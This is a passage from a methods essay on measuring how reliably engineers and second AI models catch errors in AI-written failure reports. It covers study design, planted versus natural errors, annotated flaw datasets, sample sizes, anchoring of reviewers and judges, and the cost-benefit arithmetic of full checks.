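The first four groups form a two-by-two design that pairs each reading order with each kind of question. Testing the two changes separately could miss an effect that needs both. Mahmud found such an effect when changing the instructions for three of the language models. Asking them to give their reasons before their verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the code's logic step by step lowered accuracy by 1 point if the verdict still came first, but making both changes raised it by 11 to 16 points. Anyone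 who had tried only the tracing instruction would have dropped it. Because these were language models, we can't infer from the result which combination suits engineers.

The blind group shows which mistakes engineers make without help from the AI system. If 60 per cent of the engineers in group 1 accept a wrong cause and 15 per cent of the blind group arrive at the same cause from the log, the report probably accounts for most of the difference. Groups 3 and 4 also write down a cause before they see the report, but they know an answer is coming and may put less effort into their own.

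For each of the first four groups, the company reports both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because the catch rate isn't enough by itself. In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 caught 98 per cent of the faulty designs but also rejected 59 per cent of the correct ones. For the blind group, a colleague who doesn't know which reports are wrong can count how often the causes the engineers give contradict the reports.

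Engineers should also write down why they reject a report, so that the company can check whether they found the actual fault. Another model in that study, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 74 per cent of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the actual fault in only 41 per cent.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The quickest way to make a wrong report is to change the cause in a correct one, but such errors may be too easy for engineers to catch. In the export case, if somebody replaced "retry loop" with "the file was too large" and changed nothing else, the report would still quote log lines about the repeated step. An engineer could notice the contradiction without opening the log.

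Mahmud tested 12 models on planted and natural faults in the same 42 chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 faults that AI code generators had made on their own, but only 9 of 504 that software had planted by changing a single operator. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easier to spot than a generator's own mistake, which sits in code written to look right. The planted faults therefore made the models look better at catching errors, although the models rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests.

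Software testers have long known that planted errors can differ from real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs (2022)* notes that automatically inserted bugs may use odd variable names or fit badly with the rest of the program. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software (2010)*, people who invent errors may overlook kinds that arise naturally. Planted errors have helped testers estimate how many easy errors remain in a program, but not how many difficult ones.

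Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, especially if an expert designs them to deceive. Some aren't errors at all. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "faulty" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation software. Those six accounted for half the faults the models had seemed to miss. A company should therefore have a second engineer confirm that each report meant to be wrong really is wrong.

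The AI system itself is probably the best source of wrong reports for the test. The company can run it on old failures with known causes and keep the reports that get the cause wrong. Reports that engineers corrected at the time are less suitable, because their errors may be easier to catch than the ones that got through. If the system makes too few mistakes for the test, the company can add planted errors, but it should give separate catch rates for the system's own errors and the planted ones.

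### Flaws that experts have marked

A company can try out the procedure on published material before writing its own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers that are either correct or flawed, with experts' notes on the flaws. Because the notes identify the mistake, a tester can check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason.

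| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and the language Lojban | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when arguing for either side |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | Planted by GPT-4, then checked by hand |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to 191 advanced science questions | Drafted by GPT-4, often made subtler by experts |
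| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs planted by GPT-4 in half of the solutions |

The datasets show both ways planted errors can mislead. For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked experts to write errors that would deceive a non-expert with time to search the internet. Such errors are a harder test than most natural mistakes. In Modified TheoremQA, four of the altered solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence.

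The medical dataset also gives a catch rate for natural errors in prose. Clinicians answered each question with GPT-4's long answer in view, could search online, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On the questions with a reliable answer key, a single clinician caught 44 per cent of 160 flawed answers and rejected about 8 per cent of 62 correct ones. The clinicians' descriptions of the error matched the reference description in only 34 per cent of 125 cases, although a language model judged the matches.

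Even 44 per cent may be too high. The researchers left out 97 questions on which neither clinician had chosen the official answer, and subtraction shows that GPT-4 got 95 of these wrong. Some of the official answers may have been mistaken, but others were probably right, and the questions were too hard for both clinicians. The study also had no blind group, so we don't know how many of the errors GPT-4's answers caused.

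Experts' notes can also be an unclear answer key. For 890 of the 4,843 sentences in CELS (18 per cent), only one expert saw a problem, so the researchers marked those sentences as ambiguous and excluded them from their tests. A company can do the same with failures when its experts disagree about the cause.

None of these datasets contains failure reports, and their errors come from models that are several years old. The datasets are more useful for practicing the test than for predicting how well engineers will catch errors in the company's own reports.

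### The share of wrong reports

A third of the reports in the proposed test are wrong, which is probably far more than in daily work. If only 10 per cent were wrong, an engineer would have to read 100 reports to see 10 errors. But a high error rate may make engineers more suspicious than usual, so the company should publish the rate with the results and tell every group the same thing about it.

Telling reviewers the error rate can change their verdicts. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had got only 20 per cent of the questions right. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69 per cent of the questions before this and 58 per cent afterwards. The agreement rate for the other clinicians, who shared the second review of each question, stayed at about 54 per cent. Everyone received the information at the same point, so practice or different questions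 may also explain the first clinician's change.

An engineer who expects one report in three to be wrong during a test may catch errors they would miss in an ordinary week. To check, the company could occasionally put a report it knows is wrong into the normal queue, if it has told engineers this may happen and withdraws the report before anyone acts on it. Getting a precise catch rate this way would take months, but the results could show whether the rate from the test is far too high.

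### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a catch rate of 40 per cent from one of 60 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one if it is real (80 per cent power). The number of wrong reports that engineers have to judge under each condition is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

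The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance, and 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates.

This formula treats all 97 judgements as independent, as if each came from a different engineer. But a careful engineer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few, so ten judgements by one person carry less information than ten by different people. If each engineer judges *m* wrong reports and the correlation between one engineer's answers is *r*, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten wrong reports each and a correlation of 0.1, that gives

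97 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 97 × 1.9 ≈ 185

That takes 19 engineers per condition. Having each engineer judge 30 wrong reports would reduce this to 13, but the company would need at least 10 however many reports each one judged. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that the company should replace with the value from a pilot.

The two-by-two design lets the company use the same engineers to compare both the reading orders and the questions. For reading order, it can compare groups 1 and 2 together against groups 3 and 4, and it can combine the groups by question in the same way. About ten engineers in each of the four groups are then enough for both comparisons. Testing whether the checklist helps more under one order than the other takes about four times as many people, if the company again wants to detect a difference of 20 points.

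Few companies have 40 engineers who can diagnose an export failure. With 12, split evenly between two conditions, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points. A company that size might do better to give all 12 the same procedure and measure a single catch rate to within about 12 points either way. Or each engineer could work under both conditions with different reports, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. Engineers who have used the checklist may keep asking its questions without it, so half should start with the checklist and half without.

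The analysis must also account for who made each judgement. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, simulated studies in which 16 people did 15 tasks each. When the analysis ignored which tasks belonged to the same person, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 per cent of the time. A company that made this mistake could adopt a checklist because of a chance result.

### Why agreement between reviewers is no substitute

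Measuring how often two engineers agree would take much less work, since it requires no known errors. But because of the shared influence that Beck and colleagues warned about, agreement can rise even as the review gets worse. Suppose two engineers working blind would each contradict a certain wrong cause 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They would both contradict it 36 per cent of the time and both miss it 16 per cent of the time, so they would agree in 52 per cent of cases. If reading the report first cuts each engineer's catch rate to 20 per cent, they would agree in 68 per cent of cases (4 + 64), even though each would catch only a third as many errors.

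Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Poli-Bias*, which tested whether language models treat countries even-handedly. They gave models pairs of legal scenarios in which two countries swapped roles, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how differently the models treated the two countries. Twenty people reviewed 1,000 scores from an earlier version of the judge and accepted 80.6 per cent.

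The researchers pointed out that the reviewers had seen the judge's assessments, which inflates their agreement with that judge and any similar one. They used the reviewers' labels only to adjust the judge's instructions and to choose a second judge. To validate the judges, they had two other people score 50 pairs of answers without seeing any AI assessment.

| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Claude | Second AI judge, GLM-4.7 |
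|---|---|---|
| With people who had seen an AI assessment | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| With blind annotators, all 50 pairs | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| With blind annotators, the 25 pairs chosen at random | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The drop from 0.74 to 0.50 does not measure the inflation, because the researchers chose half of the blind pairs for strong disagreement between the two AI judges. On the randomly chosen pairs, Claude's agreement with the blind reviewers was only slightly lower than with the people who had seen its assessments, and GLM-4.7's was slightly higher. Claude's lead over GLM-4.7 shrank from 0.10 to 0.03, as one would expect if the visible assessments had favoured Claude, but 25 pairs are too few to establish this. Running a blind study was still right, since nobody could have known beforehand how large the inflation would be.

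The same precaution applies to the company's answer key. Whoever establishes the true causes of the 30 failures should work from the logs and the eventual repairs. If they start from the AI's reports, they may carry its mistakes into the key, and engineers who catch those mistakes will be marked wrong.

### When a full check pays

Once the company knows its catch rate, it can work out whether reviewing every report is worth the time. Lijo gives a simple version of the calculation for short financial briefs containing nine figures. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27, and an error that escapes costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a share *e* of the briefs contains an error, a full check saves 600 × *e* minutes on average. It pays when

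600 × *e* > 27, or *e* > 0.045

The break-even error rate is therefore 4.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that a full check finds every error and never raises a false alarm, that a brief contains at most one error, and that every undetected error costs the same. It also ignores the time needed to correct any errors found.

The first two assumptions don't hold for engineers reviewing prose. Let *c* be the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, and suppose that each false alarm wastes 30 minutes. The break-even rate is then

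*e* = (27 + 30*f*) / (600*c* + 30*f*)

With a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 12.3 per cent of the reports are wrong. If the catch rate rose to 60 per cent without adding false alarms, the threshold would fall to 8.3 per cent. A review that catches fewer errors in the same time is therefore harder to justify.

A partial check may still save time for a company below the threshold. Lijo had an AI model review briefs with planted errors. It caught 32 per cent of the errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. If 2 per cent of briefs are wrong, a single lookup saves an average of 0.02 × 0.32 × 600 minutes, or about 3.8 minutes, and takes 3. The first lookup helped more than the later ones partly because the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance.

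The calculation also depends on knowing the error rate. When 30 per cent of the briefs were wrong and Lijo told the AI reviewer so, no errors escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the final briefs contained an error. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer was following time figures written into its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would behave the same way. But an engineer who relies on an outdated accuracy figure could make the same miscalculation.

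Stopping review altogether requires evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Using the same reasoning as for the 24 confirmed decisions on clinical trial protocols, Lijo estimates that a 4.5 per cent threshold requires about 67 checked outputs with no errors. This assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch 40 per cent, the company needs about 167 outputs.

### A second model as reviewer

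Handing the review to a second AI model would save the engineers' time, but models can be anchored too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight then gave lower scores on average. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

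Earlier labels had a similar influence on GPT-4.1 when it checked whether marketing messages complied with the rules. It corrected 21.6 per cent of another model's mistakes when it could not see that model's labels, but only 11.3 per cent when it could. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the other model had classified correctly. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly without a label, it switched 17 to the wrong label.

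Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on messages the other model had classified correctly, but didn't reduce the effect on scores in the one scoring task where the researchers tried it. Leaving out the earlier score or label is a more direct safeguard. In the export case, the company should give the second model the log and ask it for a cause without revealing that the first model's answer was file size. The company can then test the second model on the same 30 failures as the engineers and compare its catch and false-alarm rates with theirs.
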